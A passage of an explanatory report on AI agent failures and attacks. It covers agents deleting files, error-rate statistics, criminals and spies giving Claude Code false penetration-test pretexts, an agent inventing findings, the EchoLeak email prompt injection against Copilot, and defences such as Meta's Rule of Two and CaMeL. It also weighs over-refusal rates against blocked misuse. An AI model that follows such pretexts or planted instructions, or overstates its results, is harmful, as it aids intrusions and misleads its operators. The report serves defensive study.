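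"Access-control error" describes almost any accident with an agent, because an agent can only do what its access allows. The developer's 48,000 files could be deleted only because the agent had permission to delete them. Amazon could fairly answer that its case is more specific, since the role was broader than anyone intended, and correcting it was an obvious first step. But some jobs require permission to delete environments, so even a correct role can't prevent a mistaken deletion. Preventing one then depends on the agent's choice or on someone checking it.

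As part of its remedy, Amazon added such a check by making peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applied to agents' access. The review could catch a bad decision by an engineer or an agent, regardless of how Amazon describes the original cause.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a reason to protect the tool's reputation. The employees may resent pressure to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption. That pressure could also have led engineers to use the agent for work they would otherwise have done themselves.

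A similar argument followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's retail website. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) connects an outage to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice, narrowing the agent's permissions would not have prevented the outage, because the engineer would have been using their own.

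### How common are such errors?

These cases show that agents make damaging mistakes with access they already have, but not how often. OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the rate in January 2025, before it released its browser agent Operator. The company ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. They included a medication reminder with the wrong date and two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from many emails at once.

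With only 100 tasks, these rates are imprecise. By the usual statistical standard, 13 errors are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 21%, and five errors with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The test is also nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence of how often a coding agent from late 2026 deletes the wrong folder.

OpenAI reported that having Operator ask users for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%. If that applies evenly to all 13 errors, about one would remain per 100 tasks. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. At that rate, confirmations would stop 92% of errors if users caught every error they were shown, which is close to OpenAI's figure, but only 46% if they caught half. The 90% reduction therefore seems to depend on users being very attentive and being able to see the error. Users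 can see a wrong recipient in a draft email, but "delete the old mirror" would have looked right to the developer who lost 48,000 files.

The 500-scenario benchmark of overeager actions and Lim and Neo's test use newer models but focus more narrowly on agents exceeding their authority. They might not count a case where an agent stayed within its instructions but misread a folder. Their scenarios also present particular temptations, so the results can't be converted into errors per working day.

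Surveys of companies give much more alarming numbers. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covers one in which most firms said an agent's behavior had affected their business or customers. The survey appears to come from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems and benefits if companies worry about controlling their agents. "Gone rogue" could cover anything from a wrong answer to a deleted database, and respondents may count incidents they only suspect an agent caused.

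Even with a strict definition, the share of firms affected wouldn't give an error rate. Suppose half of all firms have at least one incident in a year. If each firm's agents take 1,000 actions a year, that implies roughly one incident per 1,400 actions. If they take 100,000, it implies roughly one per 144,000. The share of firms affected is the same in both cases, although the agents in the second are a hundred times as reliable.

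Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts cases instead of firms, and lists 188 in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it also has a commercial interest. If most of the cases are sound, the count is still useful evidence that such accidents are not limited to a few widely shared stories. But any such total depends on whether the compiler includes doubtful events. The report of 48,000 deleted files comes from a single post that has since disappeared, and Amazon denies that AI caused its outage, so a strict compiler might leave out both.

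The count also doesn't include the total number of actions or tasks from which the 188 cases came, so nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether more cases mean worse agents or just more use. Companies keep many failures private, so the true number of accidents could be far higher than any public list shows. The Stack notes, for example, that AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year.

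A company can learn more from its own records if it logs every task its agents attempt, including successes, and notes which errors it could reverse. But it needs many tasks to show that errors are rare. Ten successes in a row, like the developer's first ten repairs, are consistent with an error rate as high as 26% per task at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 tasks without an error, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The limit applies only to similar tasks, and the developer's eleventh repair seems to have been the first that required deleting a folder full of junctions.

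## Criminals and spies who gave a coding agent harmful instructions

When a user wants to cause damage, unlike in the accidents described so far, a more capable agent is more dangerous. Anthropic described two such uses of Claude Code in 2025, one by a criminal and one by spies. Anthropic is the main source for both cases and named no victims. It could see what the attackers did with Claude, but not everything they did elsewhere.

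### One criminal, at least 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money for keeping it private. The operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one place, but writes elsewhere that some exceeded $500,000. It doesn't report how many victims paid.

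The criminal gave the agent standing instructions that listed preferred methods and priorities. The agent searched for poorly protected systems, broke into networks, and extracted and sorted the data. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a criminal team. That seems plausible given the range of work, though nobody knows what this person could have done without the agent.

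### About 30 targets, and a few minutes of human work at a time

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) doesn't give the evidence for that attribution. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

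Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators picked the targets and made the main decisions, such as when to move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time in these examples was about 3 to 5%, which was enough to approve or stop the next stage.

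The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, but it built its own software to divide an attack into small tasks, give them to several copies of the agent and collect the results. At its peak, the system made several requests a second, far more than a human team could make by hand.

The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

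Victims can't rely on agents' false findings to slow attackers for long, because software can do some of the checking. A program can try an invented password and discard it with little effort from the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested the agents' findings to confirm that they gave working access before adding them to a report.

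By then, Anthropic had found attackers of every type it investigated using the spies' methods. In spring 2026, one French-speaking political activist tracked 42 targets, including parties and media organizations, and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so this one-in-three success rate isn't typical. More autonomy for the agent didn't always mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

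### A harmful request and a false pretext

When a user openly asks an agent for something harmful, such as a ransom note to a hospital, the model has enough information to refuse. A user who hides the purpose behind a false pretext is also manipulating the agent. Training a model to recognize and refuse harmful tasks helps with open requests, but even a model that refuses every task it recognizes as harmful can be deceived by a pretext.

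The spies claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Companies do pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find, which is called a penetration test. The criminal put a similar cover story in the agent's standing instructions, claiming to test networks under official support contracts.

The criminal's story should have been easier to reject. Anthropic's simulated examples of the agent's output include ransom notes and an estimate of what the stolen data would sell for on the black market, neither of which a penetration tester needs. If the examples are faithful, the agent continued despite plain evidence of extortion, so better recognition of harmful tasks could have helped.

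The spies gave the agent less evidence of their intent. Each small task looked legitimate by itself, and the copy of Claude that received it didn't have the wider malicious context. For example, security testers and intruders both routinely check whether a server accepts a certain password.

A security test is authorized if the system's owner agreed to it, but a model that sees only the conversation cannot check this directly. An honest tester and a spy can ask for the same scan of the same server in the same words. The model can ask for a contract, but the user can forge one. Asking more questions might expose a careless liar, but a prepared one would have answers ready.

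A model's objection can help the user disguise a harmful request. In an influence operation that Anthropic describes, a Russian-speaking user had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. Claude flagged the political weighting, so the user gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring.

The provider has more information than the model does in any one conversation. It can compare an account's requests over several days and notice that many small tests add up to attacks on dozens of unrelated organizations. Anthropic eventually detected the spies because of their sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. But the pretext had already worked long enough for some of the intrusions to succeed.

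A provider can also check users before giving them access. SC Media reports that Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to about 200 organizations. Vetting an organization gives the provider evidence beyond what users type in the chat, but it doesn't show what each employee will do with the model or whether someone has stolen an employee's account.

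### What refusal tests measure

The 2024 benchmark AgentHarm gave agents 110 openly malicious tasks covering 11 kinds of harm, with simulated tools so that the agents couldn't do real damage. It measured whether a model refused and, if it didn't, how much of the task it completed. Leading models at the time complied with many of the requests even without any attempt to bypass their safeguards.

In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its browser agent Operator refused 97% of the tasks in an internal test of harmful actions such as buying illegal goods. The harmful request came either at the start of a conversation or partway through. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator cautious, which also led it to refuse more harmless requests. On a separate set of chat requests, Operator refused 45% of the harmless ones, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on.

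OpenAI (2025) repeated the test of harmful actions that May, after moving Operator to its newer o3 model. Refusals of illicit tasks rose from 97% to 100%, while wrongful refusals in the agent tests fell from 30% to 13%. A better model can therefore refuse more harmful requests without refusing more legitimate ones, because it can be better at telling them apart.

Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that the spies' approach would fail. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to order regulated chemicals "for personal research purposes". Operator can refuse without knowing whether that is true, because it declines transactions in regulated substances whatever the reason. A penetration test is legal if the owner agrees, so the user's explanation matters much more. Operator also had no direct access to a command line, so its results are weak evidence about coding agents.

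The newest results for coding agents are mixed. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use that month, its larger model Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

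A newer model isn't always better at refusing, either. Anthropic found in September that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Those tests covered harmful requests in general, not only agents' work. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the responses, but an attacker who uses a model through other software may be able to omit them.

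### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Suppose 1,000 people tell an agent that they are authorized security testers, and ten are lying. A filter that catches 90% of the liars and wrongly stops 5% of the honest testers will block nine attackers and about 50 honest testers. If only one of the 1,000 is lying, the filter still blocks about 50 honest testers and stops at most one attacker. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker could do and whether the testers have another way to do their work.

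Anthropic accepted a major drawback of this kind with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. According to SC Media, its filters work in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second uses a separate classifier, a model trained to sort requests. Cybersecurity tasks that trigger the filters are blocked or sent to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back on the weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Both figures can be right if few sessions involve those subjects. In that case, most users would notice little, but professionals who defend computer systems would lose access to the strongest public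 model for much of their work.

The benefit is harder to measure. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been out only since June, and attackers blocked by its filters could switch to an older or less restricted model. Defenders can switch too, but they then have to work with a weaker tool.

### When the attacker runs the agent

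Containment did not protect the victims in these cases, because the attackers controlled the environment in which the agent ran. A sandbox on an attacker's computer would have protected the attacker's own files, and any permission prompts would have gone to the attacker for approval. According to Anthropic's simulated session summary, the user had switched confirmations off.

This leaves the provider and the victim to limit the harm. The provider can train the model to refuse, watch for misuse, and ban accounts, but a ban only works if the provider can tell who is using the model. In 2026, attackers stole AI keys from Anthropic's customers and ran their agents on them, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic describes an attacker who used one stolen key against other organizations for about three weeks. The political activist's whole month-long campaign also ran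 on stolen keys. Anthropic advises companies to guard these keys as carefully as the credentials to their production systems. An alert on unusual spending would also help, since the owner is billed for the thief's use.

An attacker can avoid the provider by downloading an open model and running it on a private machine. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and pointed to cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of AI access. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software originally meant for security testing.

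The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and thought good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. This includes fixing known flaws promptly, removing old credentials and limiting what each account can reach. These measures work whether the attacker is a person or an agent, and whatever story the attacker told the model. The agents were also noisy, which made them easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

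"Nearly all" holds only if organizations follow the advice thoroughly, which is difficult. A company that keeps 99% of its 1,000 systems in good order still has ten bad ones. A human attacker might check 50 systems at random in a day, with about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An agent that checks all 1,000 will come across all ten, and will find a way in if it recognizes any of the flaws. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". PocketOS's agent found a key of this kind, a token in an unrelated file.

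The NCSC's judgment also covers only the attacks it had seen by November. On 1 December it warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. If criminals get models like these, good practice may still stop most attacks, but a company that takes two weeks to install an update will be much less safe than before.

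### When an employer runs the agent

An employer can contain an agent that its staff use, because the employer decides which credentials the agent holds and where it runs. The employer can also check some claims of authorization that a model can't. For example, a sales employee might ask an assistant that answers questions from company files for the salaries of everyone in the department. The employee can't open the payroll folder, but the assistant runs under its own account, which can.

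The file server checks only whether the assistant may open the folder, so it returns the contents, and the model includes the salaries in its answer. The assistant has become a confused deputy, although every program worked as designed and the employee may not have meant any harm.

The company could instruct the model to refuse questions about pay, but the employee might say that the head of personnel had approved the request. As with the spies, the model would have only the user's word for this. It might also refuse a payroll clerk who really needs the figures.

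A better remedy is what Goel calls on-behalf-of authentication, in which the assistant sends the file server a token that carries the employee's own authority. The server checks whether this employee may open the payroll folder and denies access, while the payroll clerk can ask the same question and get an answer. The excuse about the head of personnel makes no difference, because the server never receives it.

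The company can also set limits for the assistant itself, so that an action goes through only if both the assistant and the user have permission for it. For example, the company might let the assistant read payroll files but not change them. Then even the payroll clerk, who can change salaries by hand, can't change them through the assistant, whether by mistake or on purpose.

The difference grows if someone steals an employee's account. Suppose the assistant's shared account can open 10,000 folders and the employee's can open 300. Through an assistant that uses the shared account, the thief can get anything in the 10,000 folders, while an assistant limited to the employee's permissions can reach only the 300 that the stolen account could already open. The assistant may still help the thief search those 300 faster, so the company needs to notice the theft and close the employee's account.

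Goel lists the drawbacks: the company has to issue and manage many more tokens, narrow permissions can interrupt work that crosses departments, and the agent becomes less independent. When the agent prepares a nightly report, for instance, no user is present whose authority it could use, so the company would have to give that job its own account with narrow permissions.

File permissions don't stop an employee from misusing files they are entitled to open, for example by having the assistant gather a customer list to take to a competitor. But the employer can record what the assistant opens and restrict where it may send data. With on-behalf-of tokens, the record can show which employee the assistant was acting for in each request. If the assistant used a shared account instead, the file server's log would show only that the assistant had opened the customer list, and an investigator would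 have to search the chat history to find out who had asked for it.

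## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in an email to a company assistant

On-behalf-of tokens keep an assistant within the permissions of the employee it works for, but they don't stop it from following an outsider's instructions while doing that employee's work. In June 2025, the security startup Aim Security showed that this could happen with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. An outsider could email an employee, and Copilot could then send internal data out of the company without the employee clicking anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

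### How an email could get data out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a company's material for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. That material includes email, and anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in the employee's inbox.

Goldman (2025) outlines the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email in the background, follows the instructions and collects sensitive data from internal files. The data then goes to the attacker. Copilot also hides where the instructions came from, so the employee can't trace what happened. According to UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack works even if the employee never reads the email. Aim called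 EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

Copilot has protections meant to limit users to their own files. These protections don't stop this attack, because the employee is allowed to open the files that Copilot collects. The outsider could therefore access those files without stealing the employee's account.

### Severity, repair and whether anyone was harmed

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, or "high", according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US score is based on the assumptions that an attacker could read data but not change it or make it unavailable, and would need no account and no action by the victim.

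Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finalized the patch that month, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the repair was unusually slow, partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Until Microsoft finished, they could do little except limit what Copilot could reach, and most had no reason to because they didn't know about the flaw.

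Microsoft says the flaw did not affect any customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites the company's disclosure that nobody had exploited it in the wild. In a vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" but adds that an attacker could automate the attack. These statements are probably not independent, because Microsoft runs the service and has the fullest records of its use. An attack that hides its source would also be hard for a customer to notice. Still, none of these accounts names a victim, and Aim kept its findings private until the fix was complete.

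### Amazon Q: instructions inside the tool itself

In July 2025, an intruder slipped destructive instructions into the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the code editor VS Code. Customers received these instructions as part of the tool, in an official release, whereas EchoLeak's instructions reached the assistant in an email it read.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held a token with too much access to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A second AWS bulletin (2025) explains that the build system could run outsiders' proposed code in an environment that held the token. A program at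 PocketOS also had a credential that allowed more than its job required.

Amazon says the malicious code reached customers but failed because of a syntax error, a mistake in how the code was written. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that the code ran when a developer started the extension, but the error made its call to Amazon Q's command-line agent fail. Amazon did not catch the code before releasing it, so its customers escaped harm only because of the intruder's mistake.

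The intruder may not have wanted the attack to work. BeyondMachines, a security site, reports that the intruder contacted the news outlet 404 Media to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". Someone with worse motives could have tested the code first. INCIBE gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.1, but it describes the code as "inert", so the score is a poor guide to what a working version could have done on computers where developers keep cloud credentials.

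Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using all copies of the old version. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the intrusion, and having a person review each change before release might have caught the code. Scanning emails and documents for planted instructions would not have helped, because the code came from a supplier that the customers trusted. A sandbox on a customer's computer could have limited the damage if the agent's commands ran inside it.

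The distinction between a tool and the material it reads isn't always clear, either. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw in software behind the same assistant. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically, even though the developer might have thought of the project as something to read.

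### Three ingredients for data theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes an agent with all three send the data out. This explains EchoLeak, because Copilot could read internal files, received email from strangers and could send data to an outside server. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), Willison called EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

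A single tool, such as an email account, can supply all three ingredients. Anyone can send text to the account, it holds private messages, and the agent can send mail from it. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier flaws that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route by which data left. That is often the least disruptive fix, since an email assistant that can't read email is of little use. But when a company connects tools from several suppliers, no supplier can see the whole combination, so the company has to find and block the routes itself.

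If a company blocks an assistant like Copilot from communicating externally, a planted instruction can't send files out, but it can still change what the assistant tells the employee. For example, a supplier's email could contain hidden text that makes the assistant give the attacker's bank account in its summary of an invoice. The employee then pays the attacker, even though the assistant only answered a question and no data leaked. If the assistant can also delete files, the hidden text might make it do that.

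If the company removes private data instead, an attacker has nothing confidential to steal but could still use the assistant to send phishing messages. If it removes untrusted content, outsiders can no longer plant instructions in what the assistant reads, but the assistant can still make mistakes or follow a harmful request from its own user. The company may also have bought the assistant for work this rules out, such as summarizing a supplier's email.

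The condition is therefore a good test for one kind of theft. Willison later acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) that it leaves out "even nastier risks" from agents with powerful tools.

### Meta's rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) covers more of those risks. It says that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state (such as by altering a file or database) or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously, and a human or "another reliable means of validation" should check its actions.

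Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer could restrict the assistant to email from trustworthy senders, remove its access to sensitive data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. Any of these would interrupt the attack, though none offers complete protection.

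A trustworthy sender can unknowingly forward an attacker's text or lose control of an account, so the filter has to check who wrote each passage as well as who sent it. In Meta's example of a coding agent for internal systems, a filter screens everything the agent reads based on who wrote it. The filter will sometimes reject harmless material, so Meta adds human review for those cases.

Meta's diagram originally described an agent that had untrustworthy inputs and could change state as "safe" if it had no sensitive access. Willison objected that such an agent could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters for the user's security, so the agent would have to work in a tight sandbox or away from production. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

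The reply largely answers the objection, but it depends on the company knowing which systems the agent can reach. Anyone who classified PocketOS's agent by its assigned task, which was in staging, would have been wrong about which systems it could reach.

Checking drafts does not solve the problem of the false bank account, because the assistant can mislead the employee without sending anything. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, which is reasonable for a restaurant recommendation but not for a large payment. Meta also warns that a user may blindly confirm an action, in which case the human check adds no protection.

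The rule also allows the accidents described earlier. The agent that deleted 48,000 files apparently complied with it, because it had only two of the three properties, access to valuable data and the ability to change it. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and doesn't replace least privilege.

The rule can also fail when it is applied to each session separately. Suppose an agent reads a website with a hidden instruction in one session and saves notes containing that instruction to a shared folder. The next day, another agent with production credentials opens the notes and treats them as the company's own writing. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but the website's instruction has reached an agent that can access production systems. To prevent this, the company has to keep track of where text came from, even after it has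 been copied or summarized.

Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session. The agent can start by using the internet without access to sensitive systems or data, then connect to internal systems after the developer has switched off its external communication. Communication then has to stay off for the rest of the session, because text from the websites is still in the prompt and an instruction in it could make the agent send out internal data.

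### CaMeL: fix the plan before reading the data

Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require either mandatory controls around agents or a clearer separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed such a design earlier in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They called it CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability is a label recording where a piece of data came from and who may read it.

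CaMeL develops an idea Willison had in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how DeepMind's researchers found and fixed a flaw in his design.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the March price list to the address in Anna's last email. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

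```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
file    = get_file("March price list")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, not an AI model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted, because an outsider may have written some of it. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label because it came from the email. The price list has its own label, which can specify who may read it.

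Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. The policy might allow a file to go to an address the company already trusts and require the employee's approval for any other. The email to Anna would then go out immediately if her address is in the company's directory; otherwise, the employee would see the address and decide whether to send the file.

Suppose Anna's email quotes an outsider's message with a hidden instruction to collect salary records and send them elsewhere. An ordinary agent would read this instruction in the same prompt as the employee's request and might follow it. With CaMeL, the privileged model never reads the instruction, and the program doesn't open the salary records. The instruction could still mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, so the most it can do here is return the attacker's address instead of Anna's.

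That was the flaw in Willison's original design, which would have sent the price list to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter still has a record that the address came from an untrusted email, so it asks the employee or refuses. This check doesn't depend on recognizing the hidden instruction, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

### Results, costs and remaining risks

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents tasks in simulated settings, such as a bank or a workplace chat, and plants instructions in the material they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in completed tasks "comparatively modest" and says CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defenses, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request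 after it. When *CapLite* (2026) tested AgentDojo's version of the repeated-request defense on eight models, 969 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

A company's own loss could be larger or smaller, depending on what its employees ask for. CaMeL suits requests whose steps are clear from the start, such as sending a known file. A request to "do whatever Anna asks in her email" is much harder, because the privileged model has to write the plan without reading the email. If Anna wants a meeting moved, the plan needs a calendar step that isn't in the request. An ordinary agent can read the email before deciding what to do, but this also lets an attacker redirect it.

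Other researchers have openly accepted this trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction may barely affect a company that wants an assistant to process invoices in a fixed way, but it would be much more limiting for a programmer who wants an agent to investigate an unfamiliar bug.

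CaMeL also takes more time and work. *ToolFence* (2026) ran it on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than lightweight defenses, partly because CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. Someone also has to write the security policies and update them when tools or suppliers change. CaMeL's developers warned that users who get too many approval requests may approve them all. Suppose an employee sends 20 files a day to addresses found in emails, and half of the addresses are new. The employee would get ten approval requests a day, or about 2,500 in a working year, almost all for legitimate addresses, and might no longer be reading the requests by the time an attacker's address appears.

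Some manipulations never trigger an approval request. Hidden text could make the quarantined model return a different address that the company also trusts, so that the price list goes to the wrong supplier. A policy that checked whether the recipient may read the file could stop this, but only if somebody had labeled the file correctly. Hidden text could also falsify a summary, as in the invoice example, because CaMeL controls where data may go but doesn't check whether it is true.

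Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) state in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's security model treats the user's prompt as trusted. CaMeL was therefore not built to stop the attack in Anthropic's exercise, where an employee was tricked into running an outsider's prompt that sent out cloud credentials. A strict policy might still have blocked the transfer, but the plan would have come from the attacker. CaMeL was also not built to stop a user with bad intentions. A model can also write a mistaken plan from an honest request, and CaMeL will run it if the policy allows each step.

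Conventional containment has a different weakness, because a sandbox that lets an agent send email can't distinguish a legitimate message from one containing stolen data. Data can also leak through an approved domain, as a later section explains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore recommends combining a sandbox, which limits the systems the agent can reach, with CaMeL, which checks what data each action uses.

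### What researchers added in 2026

CaMeL checks each tool call separately, when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL might detect this only after the agent has spent a long time analyzing an alert. CaMeL also can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed", because no single tool call shows whether that will happen.

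Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan's code into a map of the possible sequences of steps, and conventional software searches the map for a sequence that breaks a rule. If the software finds one, it sends a description of the problem to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the search can reject some safe plans. CaMeLoT still can't check rules that depend on actual data, such as who may read a particular file, until the plan runs.

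*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the CaMeL design to several agents, where an instruction planted in one agent's database can spread when that agent passes its results to another. *CapLite* is designed for small models. CaMeL needs a privileged model that can write a correct program, and a company that runs a small model to save money or keep data on its own computers may not have one. CapLite doesn't have the model write the parts that security depends on.

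*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces least privilege in the kernel, the core of an operating system. In tests based on AgentDojo, the agent could see a description of every function but could use only those it had permission for. If a task only requires reading a bank balance, the agent needs no permission to send money, and without it a planted instruction to send some would fail even if the model obeyed it. Paying a bill does require that permission, so a planted instruction could still change the recipient. CaMeL's labels are better suited to that problem.

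The test also gave the kernel unusually good information, because each task's permissions came from AgentDojo's own reference solution. The paper describes these as the permissions a careful author would grant. A company has no reference solution for requests it hasn't received yet. Granting too few permissions makes the agent fail until somebody adds more, and granting extra ones to avoid this weakens the protection.

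Most research has focused on attacks rather than on limits of this kind. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defenses. About 56 of the papers dealt with what goes into an agent, including prompt injection, and only about four with what comes out, such as misused tools and escapes from sandboxes. The newer designs are starting to fill that gap, but CapLite, ToolFence and the seL4 system all rely on AgentDojo's simulated tasks for evidence. These simulations can show that a planted instruction fails, but they don't measure how many approval requests an employee will read carefully after a year of using the system.

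## Tests of planted instructions and what their success rates mean

In the summer of 2026, two tests of coding agents gave nearly opposite results. In one, planted instructions never succeeded against three of Anthropic's models. In the other, Google's coding agent agreed to run a hidden harmful command about 96% of the time. These results are attack success rates, the share of attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants. They can both be correct because the tests used different agents and different kinds of planted text, and counted success differently.

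### The two tests

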